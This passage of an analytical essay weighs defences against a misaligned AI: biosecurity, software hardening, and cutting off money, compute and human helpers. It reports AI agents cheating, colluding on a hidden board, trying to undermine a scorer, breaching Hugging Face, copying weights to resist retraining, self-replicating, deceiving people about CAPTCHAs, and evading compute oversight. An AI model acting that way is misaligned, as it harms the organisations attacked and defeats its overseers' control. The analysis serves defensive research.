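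Their argument is strong when applied to vaccines and drugs, which defenders can't finish until they know what they are fighting. It is weaker when applied to an ultraviolet lamp installed a year earlier, which is already running when the attack comes. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well cleaning the air prevents infection, and the trials so far give Buterin less support than he needs.

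Buterin replies that defenders will have AI too. He objects that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, even though cancer is cured by 2029 in the same scenario. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings. He would also expect people by then to wear devices that make and inject treatments against new infections as they appear.

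Kokotajlo partly agreed. He accepted that careful preparation could foil any one strategy for a violent takeover, including bioweapons, and that a rival aligned AI working with a technology company could deploy the countermeasures in time. But he feared that defenders six months behind would still lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He also doubted that there would be an aligned rival to develop the countermeasures.

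Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, since both a takeover and the building of physical infrastructure would take years. That may be true of an AI that needs to build an industrial base before it attacks. But in a biological attack, the defenders probably have far more to build than the attacker. Hay and colleagues assumed 15 filters for each of England's roughly 15,000 care homes, or about 225,000 filters, not counting schools, trains or private houses. They put the cost at up to £154 million over five years.

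Defenders can make up for this by starting early, and Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology. Yudkowsky was less hopeful that anyone would use the time. He pointed out in the same discussion that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences against the next disaster.

### Which attackers the defences would stop

An AI agent that goes beyond its assigned task has little reason to start an epidemic. If one mishandled a pathogen in a laboratory, filters and isolation would limit the spread as they would after a human accident.

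Biological defences are most useful against an AI that strikes early, because it has little time to study them or get round them. Screening could stop it before it released a pathogen, and cleaner air could slow the spread afterwards. The AI wouldn't be deterred, so the equipment would have to be in place before it attacked.

An AI outside its developer's control could be harder to stop, because it may have months to find the gaps and recruit helpers. The same defences would still make its attack harder and probably save lives, but nothing in the trials suggests they would reliably contain a disease chosen to get round them.

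These defences would fail against a trusted AI that manages the ventilation, reads the sequencing data and designs the vaccines. The most important safeguard here is Buterin's condition that physical security be run by local authorities outside the AI's control. A caretaker can look after a plug-in filter with no network connection, and the AI would need someone to switch it off in person. Sequencing is much harder to protect because people rely on computers to interpret the sequences.

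## Testing software defences

Air filters and sequencing machines offer little protection if an attacker can break into the computers that run them. Buterin says his biological defences depend on securing those computers, which he expects the world to do. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defenders, though he acknowledges that mainstream expert opinion is less optimistic. But his argument is about what software could become, and an attack in the next few years would target the software that hospitals and power stations already have.

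### Four advantages for the defender

A developer can look for flaws before anyone else sees the product. Buterin expects AI tools to do this automatically whenever programmers change the code, so a developer whose tools are as good as the attacker's would find the flaws before release. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes an early case in which Google used AI to find a flaw in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before release.

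Murphy and Stone also describe an argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that this advantage grows with effort. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed piece of software contains a limited number of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them. If each finds 10 per cent, the attacker will, on average, have found nine flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 at 50 per cent and falls back to nine at 90 per cent. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

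The defender may have to find nearly every flaw, though. Even when each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of having found at least one that the defender missed. Software also keeps changing, and Murphy and Stone note that new features, and even repairs, can introduce new flaws.

Formal verification, which ARIA now funds, can rule out a whole class of flaws by proving that a program meets a written specification. Someone testing an infusion pump might try a thousand doses, whereas a proof can show that the software never sets a dose above the limit, whatever numbers it receives. The proof can't show that the pump's motor delivers the dose the software sets.

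Isolation limits the harm from flaws that remain. A phone's operating system keeps programs apart, so an intruder who gets into a game can't read the banking app's data without finding a second flaw in the barrier between them. If the intruder has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding both is 1 per cent. Isolation therefore makes attacks harder as well as less damaging. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the balance between offence and defence can refer to either the difficulty of an attack or the damage it does.

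However, the barrier is also software and can have flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced a benchmark in March 2026 to test whether AI agents can break through such barriers. The risk of flaws is a reason to keep the trusted code small, meaning the code that must be correct for the rest of the system to be safe. At one flaw per 1,000 lines, ten million lines of trusted code would contain 10,000 flaws, while ten thousand lines would contain ten. The shorter program is also much easier to verify.

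### Buterin's evidence

Buterin supports his forecast by extrapolating a chart of bugs per 1,000 lines of code over time. The figures come from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The tool can misread a source or combine studies that counted different things, so the chart is weak evidence until someone checks it against the original studies.

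Even an accurate chart would leave open whether software is becoming more secure overall. Buterin's trendline assumes top-quality security techniques, which many organisations don't use, and most bugs don't let an intruder in. If the number of bugs per line of code halves while the amount of code doubles, the total stays the same. Murphy and Stone cite the researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably create "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

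Buterin's argument from the four mechanisms is better, and it doesn't depend on the chart. He accepts that some bugs will persist, for two reasons. People's intentions are complicated, so a program can follow its specification exactly and still do something nobody wanted. And where security isn't critical, companies will use better tools to write more software instead of safer software. He thinks neither reason applies when the question is whether an attacker can take complete control of "the thing keeping us alive". This is persuasive for a ventilator, which has one job, but less so for an electricity network, whose operators must be able to cut off the power, so its software has to tell a legitimate order from a malicious one.

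He adds that if the 100 million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027* couldn't write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. That is a fair point about whether such code is possible, but in the scenario the copies belong to the attacker, so the defenders wouldn't necessarily get the code.

Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, reject the goal of perfect prevention because they consider absolute security neither achievable nor economically sustainable. They want systems that keep working during an attack and recover afterwards. A hospital could combine prevention with recovery by using verified software in its ventilators and keeping good backups for everything else. But recovery works best when the attack ends. An AI that survives its failures can attack again, and the hospital would have to restore its records each time.

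Buterin concedes that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. His forecast therefore depends on defenders getting comparable tools in time and fixing the flaws they find.

### How many known flaws stay open

If people discover flaws at a steady rate, the number of known but unrepaired flaws equals the discovery rate times the average repair time. An organisation that learns of 10 flaws a day and takes 30 days to repair each one has 300 open at any moment. Cutting the repair time to three days reduces that number to 30.

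Better discovery tools can undo that gain. If AI raises the discovery rate to 100 flaws a day and repairs still take three days, the organisation is back to 300 unrepaired flaws. Intertek's *Putting Frontier AI to the Test* (2026) describes a month-long British government pilot in which teams used frontier AI to scan code at nine public bodies. Such scans find flaws before attackers do, but at first they make the list of known flaws longer.

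An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. Suppose each flaw has a 1 per cent chance of letting a particular intruder in, independently of the others. With 300 flaws, the chance that at least one works is 95 per cent. With 30, it is 26 per cent, so fixing nine-tenths of the flaws reduces the risk by less than three-quarters. Isolation helps because the intruder then needs a combination of flaws rather than just one.

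Old equipment keeps the backlog high even in a well-run organisation. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, or installing an update may mean shutting down a factory. Suppose the organisation finds ten flaws a day and repairs nine of them in three days each, but the tenth is in an old machine and takes 300 days. It then has 9 × 3 + 1 × 300 = 327 flaws open, more than the 300 it would have if every repair took 30 days. If nobody can repair the old machines, the backlog grows until the organisation replaces or disconnects them.

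Murphy and Stone argue that most companies are in this position or a worse one. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Yet according to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), defenders sometimes have only days to fix a flaw after it is disclosed.

AI can also speed up repairs. The same update reports a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which AI found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent. That is impressive at such a scale, but at least 39 per cent of the planted flaws remained unpatched. The update also warns that AI coding assistants can add flaws to widely used software.

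### What AI attackers can already do

AISI tests models' ability to attack in two ways. In its short tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single self-contained system. In its "cyber ranges", the model has to work through a whole simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

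AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to finish this range. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower, a second range |
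|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. On the hardest short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 71.4 per cent, a gap within the margin of error.

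AISI also estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The margin is unclear because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models solved almost all of them. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, so its estimates understate what the models could do with a higher limit.

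Later models are even stronger. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built from real systems. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, no defender responds, and it is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a more demanding set of simulated networks, in which leading models completed some realistic attacks but were unreliable. They missed ways in, gave different results on repeated runs and fell for honeypots, decoy systems meant to expose intruders. They also left warning signs when under pressure from defences. Monitoring therefore still gives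 defenders a real chance if someone responds to an alarm by cutting the intruder off.

Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence about how customers use a model when its developer can close their accounts, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do when acting for itself on unmonitored computers.

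Open-weight models soon gain the same abilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the best of them four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Bernardi and colleagues had hoped that such a lag would let defenders use the strongest systems first. A few months may be enough to update a web server, but probably not to replace the controllers in a water plant. Attempts are also getting cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length range run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At the lower price, $1,000 would pay for about 840 runs.

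### The gap in autonomy

Designers give offensive AI systems more autonomy than defensive ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) classified 47 offensive systems and 35 defensive ones by how much they could do without human approval. Thirty-nine of the offensive systems (83 per cent) could plan and carry out an entire task with little or no human involvement, compared with only five of the defensive systems (14 per cent).

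Defenders have good reasons for this caution. If a defensive AI mistakes a nurse's late-night login for an intruder and disconnects the ward's computers, it causes the kind of disruption an attacker would. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, whereas attackers can use whatever works. But caution causes delays, and an alert at two in the morning may wait hours for someone to approve a response while the attacking AI continues.

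The survey covers research systems, and many of the offensive ones ran in sandboxes where mistakes did no harm, so the gap may look different in real attacks. It also measures how much authority designers gave each system, not its capability. Defenders could narrow the gap by letting AI take small, reversible steps on its own, such as suspending one account for ten minutes. Repairs are harder to automate safely. According to Shahriar and colleagues, even the best repair agents have low success rates when a patch has to both remove the flaw and keep the program working.

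### When the attacker is a misaligned AI

Fixing a software flaw protects against any attacker, but Murphy and Stone show that many companies owe their safety to a lack of attackers. People with the necessary skills are scarce, many prefer well-paid legal jobs, and the police have caught some of the rest. A company with poor security may therefore escape attack because nobody finds it worth the trouble. A misaligned AI can copy its skills and doesn't fear prison. It may also have a reason to attack any company, even a bakery with no secrets, because it could run on the company's computers.

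Hardening gives much less protection against an AI that already has valid access. If a company lets an AI agent make payments, even flawless payment software will send the money wherever the agent directs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions that an early version of Mythos Preview posted internal code on a public website against its user's intent. An agent that can read a file and use the internet can post that file without exploiting a software flaw. Isolation and narrow permissions still help, because they limit what the agent can reach.

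These measures work well against an agent that exceeds its task, provided its permissions are narrow. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a model given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt might have worked against weaker security. But Hugging Face did not keep such agents out in July. That same month, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of AISI's test agents, which had open internet access, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

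Hardened software should also hold back an AI that is outside its developer's control where owners install updates quickly. But such an AI can try many targets for months, and it needs only some of them to be out of date.

An AI that attacks early would probably choose fragile targets such as power grids, where flaws in old equipment go unfixed longest. Isolation may be the most useful defence there, because an operator can disconnect an old controller from the internet without fixing it. If the AI attacks from inside its developer's systems, its existing access gets it past some barriers.

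Hardening software mostly fails to protect against a trusted AI, because the AI already runs the systems. If the AI also looks for flaws for its owner, it can choose which ones to report.

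## Testing whether an AI can be denied money, computing power and human help

An AI that has left its developer's control may have no reason to attack anyone for months. It could write software for customers under a false name, rent servers with the income and pay people to do physical tasks. Secure software wouldn't stop this, because the AI wouldn't be breaking into anything. Defenders would have to cut off its money, computing power and human help, mostly with access-based defences such as identity checks at banks and cloud companies.

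### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR calls this threat "rogue replication", meaning that AI systems can avoid being shut down and can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people. The idea goes back to a framework METR proposed in July 2023. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the framework's steps included making money, through freelance work or cybercrime, and spending it on more computing power.

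METR described the stages of rogue replication in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. The AI first has to get out of its developer's control, for instance because someone steals its weights. It then has to earn money, use it to get processors and run more copies of itself on them, which can earn more money. Finally, it has to survive once the authorities start looking for it. METR set the threshold for large-scale replication at 10,000 processors as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. As an example of how the AI could earn money, METR used a 5 per cent share of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send money to the wrong account.

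METR found no decisive barrier to any of this, although its researchers disagreed about how likely it was. The finding is limited because METR reasoned about the stages without observing an AI go through them. Several barriers can also stop most attempts when combined, even if none is decisive. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages would get through all four only about 6 per cent of the time.

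### What 5 per cent of a fraud would pay for

IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts 2025 losses from business email compromise at $3 billion. The news site CyberScoop gives a more exact figure, almost $3.05 billion. Five per cent of that is about $152.5 million a year, or $418,000 a day.

Renting one H100 all year means paying for 8,760 hours. IntuitionLabs checked price lists in October 2026 and found that the cloud companies Runpod and Lambda charged $3.99 an hour, while Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid capacity. Nebius raised its price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Some customers pay less. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites market data showing a rate close to $3 in August.

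| Price per H100-hour | H100s that $152.5m rents for a year | Share of reported email fraud needed for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (market rate, August) | 5,800 | 8.6% |
| $3.99 (Runpod, Lambda) | 4,360 | 11.5% |
| $4.50 (Nebius) | 3,870 | 12.9% |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | 2,920 | 17.1% |

At all of these prices the AI falls well short of METR's threshold. To reach it, the AI would need to rent H100s for $1.74 an hour. In January, when the market rate was just under $2, the same income would have rented about 8,700 H100s. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen this year by 35 per cent for the H100 and 160 per cent for the newer H200.

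The FBI counts only the losses that people report to it, so actual losses are larger. But criminals don't keep everything their victims lose, because banks freeze some transfers and money launderers take a cut. If the AI kept 70 per cent, it could rent about 3,050 processors at $3.99.

The type of fraud makes a bigger difference. Reported losses from investment fraud came to $8.6 billion, and five per cent of that would rent 12,300 processors at the same price, while five per cent of reported ransomware losses would rent 46. So an AI could reach the threshold by running an extremely successful criminal enterprise, but not a modest one. An enterprise that size is also hard to hide, because if each email fraud brought in $50,000, the AI would need about 3,050 victims a year, and any of them might call the police.

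We also can't judge how dangerous an AI is from the number of processors it has. A mid-sized open-weight model can run on two H100s, so 4,360 H100s would run 2,180 copies. If a stronger model needed 64 H100s, the same 4,360 would run 68 copies, though each could work on many tasks at once.

### Copying without paying

An AI could steal computing power instead of renting it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could break into a server, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Earlier experiments had given the model access to the target, but in this one it had to find a security flaw that the researchers had planted.

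The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of the attempts in which it didn't refuse. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Opus cannot access its own weights, so it copied those of a Qwen model. In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, each copy attacked the next machine, and less than three hours later working copies were also running in Finland and India.

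However, the targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and no further defences, and exposed login details in a way that real websites rarely do. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack. Outside the test, it would have to find poorly protected servers with suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck. They tested only whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it would choose to.

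On that second question, they report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In another experiment they describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. A motive can therefore appear under special conditions, but nobody has shown that current models have a lasting one.

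As models did better on replication tests, the leading companies gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but dropped it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. A future model's ability to replicate well may therefore not delay its release by itself.

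Publishing a model's weights also removes METR's first stage, because nobody needs to steal them. In some of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. This is a direct drawback of spreading AI widely, although the copies are only as capable as the published model.

### Checks on customers, accounts and payments

Banks and some cloud companies ask new customers to prove who they are. An AI acting alone has no passport, so a careful check could stop it from opening an account. The check does little if a person opens the account in their own name and gives the AI the password. That person may be helping willingly, or may have been deceived into believing they are setting up servers for a foreign employer. An AI that one company rejects can also try another, so the checks only work if nearly all providers use them.

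Even so, checks make the AI depend on more people. Suppose cloud companies let each new customer rent eight processors before asking what they are for. The AI in the budget would need 545 accounts to rent 4,360 processors. If each account had a different holder, and each holder had a 1 per cent chance of going to the police during the year, at least one would almost certainly do so. Helpers who were deceived are more likely to talk than willing ones, because they haven't knowingly done anything wrong. But if the helpers don't know about each other, a report may lead the police to only eight of the processors.

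*Proof of personhood* is a narrower check that an account belongs to some human, ideally one with no other account, without necessarily revealing who that is. Strong versions could stop an AI from creating a million fake customers or freelancers, but they can't detect whether a person has lent their account to an AI. A weak version, the CAPTCHA puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, has already failed this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that, in evaluations, models could persuade people to solve the puzzles for them by claiming to have poor eyesight. A limit of one account per person would still prevent one helper from opening hundreds.

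Fraud prevention works better against an AI with helpers, because much of it doesn't depend on who is attempting the fraud. If an accounts clerk phones a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details, a fake request to change them fails however many accomplices the AI has. Banks can also delay payments, which is useful because most of the money in business email compromise moves by wire transfer. Victims of investment fraud more often pay in cryptocurrency, where there may be no bank to stop the payment.

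An AI that makes less money from one type of fraud can switch to another crime. The ten costliest types of crime in IC3's list add up to about $18.3 billion. Renting ten thousand H100s at $3.99 an hour would cost about $350 million a year, or less than 2 per cent of that total. Halving one type of fraud is well worth doing for its victims, but it wouldn't by itself keep an adaptable AI below METR's threshold.

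### Tracking computers and competing for work

Governments could also require data centres to report large clusters of processors and who is using them. This goes further than the chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because it can reveal misuse of chips that were bought legally. It is most useful against an AI trying to train a more capable successor, which takes many processors with fast connections between them.

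Running existing copies is easier to hide. If the law required reports only on clusters of 1,000 processors or more, an AI could spread 4,360 processors over 44 sites without appearing in any report. A model too large for one site would get less work done this way, because it would have to keep sending data between sites over slow connections. That slowdown doesn't protect people from smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single processor in the tests, and Air and colleagues think it is small enough for the best consumer graphics cards.

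Human helpers also make computing power harder to track. A willing helper can register a company and report its cluster accurately except for who controls it, and a deceived helper may believe the whole report is true. Inspectors would have to examine what the processors were doing instead of who had rented them, which would intrude much more on ordinary businesses. Buterin hoped defensive technology would make this kind of surveillance unnecessary.

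A different approach is to let lawful AI systems take the profitable work first. This fits the diffusion-and-defence strategy well, because it relies on capable AI being common. Suppose a copy of a rogue AI needs two H100s, which together rent for about $8 an hour. If thousands of lawful systems offer the same programming work at $8 an hour, the rogue copy can cover its rent but can't save anything to pay for a second copy. A human helper who sells the work as their own, whether willing or deceived, doesn't change this, because customers still pay the same low price.

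Competition from lawful customers may already be limiting how much computing power an AI can rent. Demand for AI computing has helped push up rental prices, and as the January comparison shows, an AI on a fixed income can rent fewer processors when prices rise. No government planned this as a defence, and it would disappear if prices fell again.

A serious gap in this approach, though, is that lawful systems can't compete with a rogue AI for the proceeds of theft or fraud. An AI that runs on stolen computers pays no rent, so it profits from any wage above zero. An AI with a wealthy supporter might not need to earn money at all. The approach works best against an AI that tries to earn its money honestly, which is probably the least dangerous kind, although its plans could change.

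### Whether anyone could shut down scattered copies

*The AI Risk Spectrum* takes the pessimistic view that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective. Air and colleagues similarly warn that a spreading population of agents would have no single off switch. They found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas the typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. If the AI kept finding suitable machines, it could complete at least 240 rounds of copying before the first victim noticed.

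These arguments show that finding every copy would be very hard. Governments have rarely eliminated criminal networks completely, and an AI that divided itself into separate cells would have some of the same advantages. But authorities could shrink the population without finding every copy at once, as long as they removed copies faster than the AI could replace them.

Suppose an AI earns enough to increase its number of copies by 10 per cent a month. If the authorities find and shut down 15 per cent a month, the population shrinks by 5 per cent a month and halves in just over a year. If they find only 5 per cent, it doubles in about the same time. Imperfect measures therefore matter, because a customer check that delays each new account, or a fraud warning that cuts the AI's income, lowers the growth rate even when it catches nobody.

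Growth also makes an AI easier to find, because more copies mean more fraud victims, rented accounts and helpers. Copying leaves traces too, which Air and colleagues say include large file transfers, unusual processor use and network scanning. They add that many legitimate companies produce similar traffic, so defenders would have to sort through many false alarms.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that evolution would favour the AI, because copies that hide well would outlast the others. That could happen, but only if the copies differ. The AI would have to alter itself, and many alterations would make it worse. Defenders also learn from each copy they find, particularly if other copies use the same methods.

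Even a failed shutdown might leave only a small problem. A few hundred hidden copies would have far less computing power than the leading companies and would probably fall behind their newest models. But if governments halted AI development because misalignment had turned out to be a serious danger, the hidden AI would continue its own development and could slowly catch up. Governments able to enforce a halt would presumably also control processors tightly enough to limit such an AI, though servers nobody can find are much harder to stop than a company with employees and a known address.

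Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would stop only hidden copies running on chips with the mechanism built in, so copies on older chips or home computers could keep running. Shutting down scattered copies is therefore difficult but not hopeless, and is most practical when the model needs large, specialised machines and the search starts early.

### An AI that already has the computers

METR has become more interested in AI systems that don't need to earn or rent anything. But rogue replication was still one of its two main concerns when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR thought models developed over the next six months were very unlikely to manage it, because they would have to work reliably while police and fraud-prevention teams tried to catch them. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. The forecast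 ran only until about May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring as the organization's main lines of work. Its next large assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies had given METR unusual access, though any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

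Identity checks and fraud prevention are irrelevant to a rogue deployment, because the AI is using processors that the company already runs and pays for. The nearest equivalent is for the company to account for its own processors and investigate any work that no employee requested. Outside checks also fail when a trusted AI manages an organisation's spending, because the customer is genuine, so someone other than the AI has to review the bills.

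An agent that goes beyond its task is much easier to restrain, since it usually depends on the budget its user gave it. A fixed spending limit and a requirement that a person approve payments would stop most attempts to buy more computing power. They wouldn't stop the agent from using a server left unsecured.

Denying an AI money, computing power and human help does little to prevent an early strike, because the AI attacks with computers it already has or can quickly steal. Denial matters more if the attack creates chaos but doesn't succeed. The AI still needs all three to survive, and banks and cloud companies that can freeze accounts quickly could keep it from recovering. Only an AI running outside its developer's control has to get past these measures from the start. They could keep such an AI small for longer, particularly if it has few human helpers, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

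## What the 2026 incidents show about defended targets facing AI agents

AISI's simulated networks contained no defenders, so the tests couldn't show what happens when someone notices an AI agent and tries to stop it. In 2026, several organisations had to respond to AI agents that had entered their systems without being told to. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a running timeline of such incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face is the most useful case because both the company and a team of outside investigators published detailed accounts.

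### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through one named flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending to isolate them from one another. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the named flaw, so the task was impossible for many agents.

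*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. The main message board opened late on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on it, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

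The agents soon divided up the work. One took over the notes of an agent that was running out of budget and issued hundreds of assignments, which other agents split further. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling each other's experiments. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began to publish cryptographic keys for signing their messages. Some gave up their chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest.

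Much of this coordination was poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead, and several made confident but wrong predictions about system resets. Wijk and colleagues still think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the case doesn't show how systems from rival companies would treat each other.

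Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that OpenAI at first described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding other ways to get the answers. Cotra later wrote, in a passage quoted by Platformer, that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so they could undermine it. An AI classifier found signs of interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, but it also found interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. OpenAI had not included a transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

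Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server release files, and hundreds of others joined in, bringing the total to about 700. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for some hours took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted the problem, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

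Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part. It concluded that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should avoid them. A different agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to private data, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). No agent alerted a human, and a search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

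### An open-weight model for the responders

Hugging Face discovered the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. A pattern across several alerts revealed the intrusion. The agents had been inside part of its network for about two and a half days, from early Saturday 11 July until Monday 13 July. Hugging Face fixed the flaws they used, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

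Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or its own software. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, citing OpenAI's later report, adds that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and that some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had delayed its response.

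The responders then had to read more than 17,000 logged events to work out what the agents had done. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction by the company, which counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own computers. It says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

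This is good but narrow evidence that defenders benefit from models nobody can withhold from them, which is one claim of the diffusion-and-defence strategy. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the attack and find which credentials to replace, but the company doesn't say that this model raised the alarm or stopped the agents.

Besides releasing open weights, another possible remedy is for providers to switch off safeguards on hosted models for vetted responders. OpenAI did this for Wijk and colleagues when they ran into the same kind of safeguard while using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. But a company would need to arrange such access before an attack, and in this case one of the models that a provider might have offered had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but says it is not arguing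 against safeguards on hosted models.

### The developer found out a week later

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. One of them gained administrator control of the package store on 26 June. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some tests to investigate. It fixed the flaw and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages the agents had left for each other. This closed one route but didn't change what made the agents look for another, and agents in the restarted tests were leaving each other messages again within about 20 hours.

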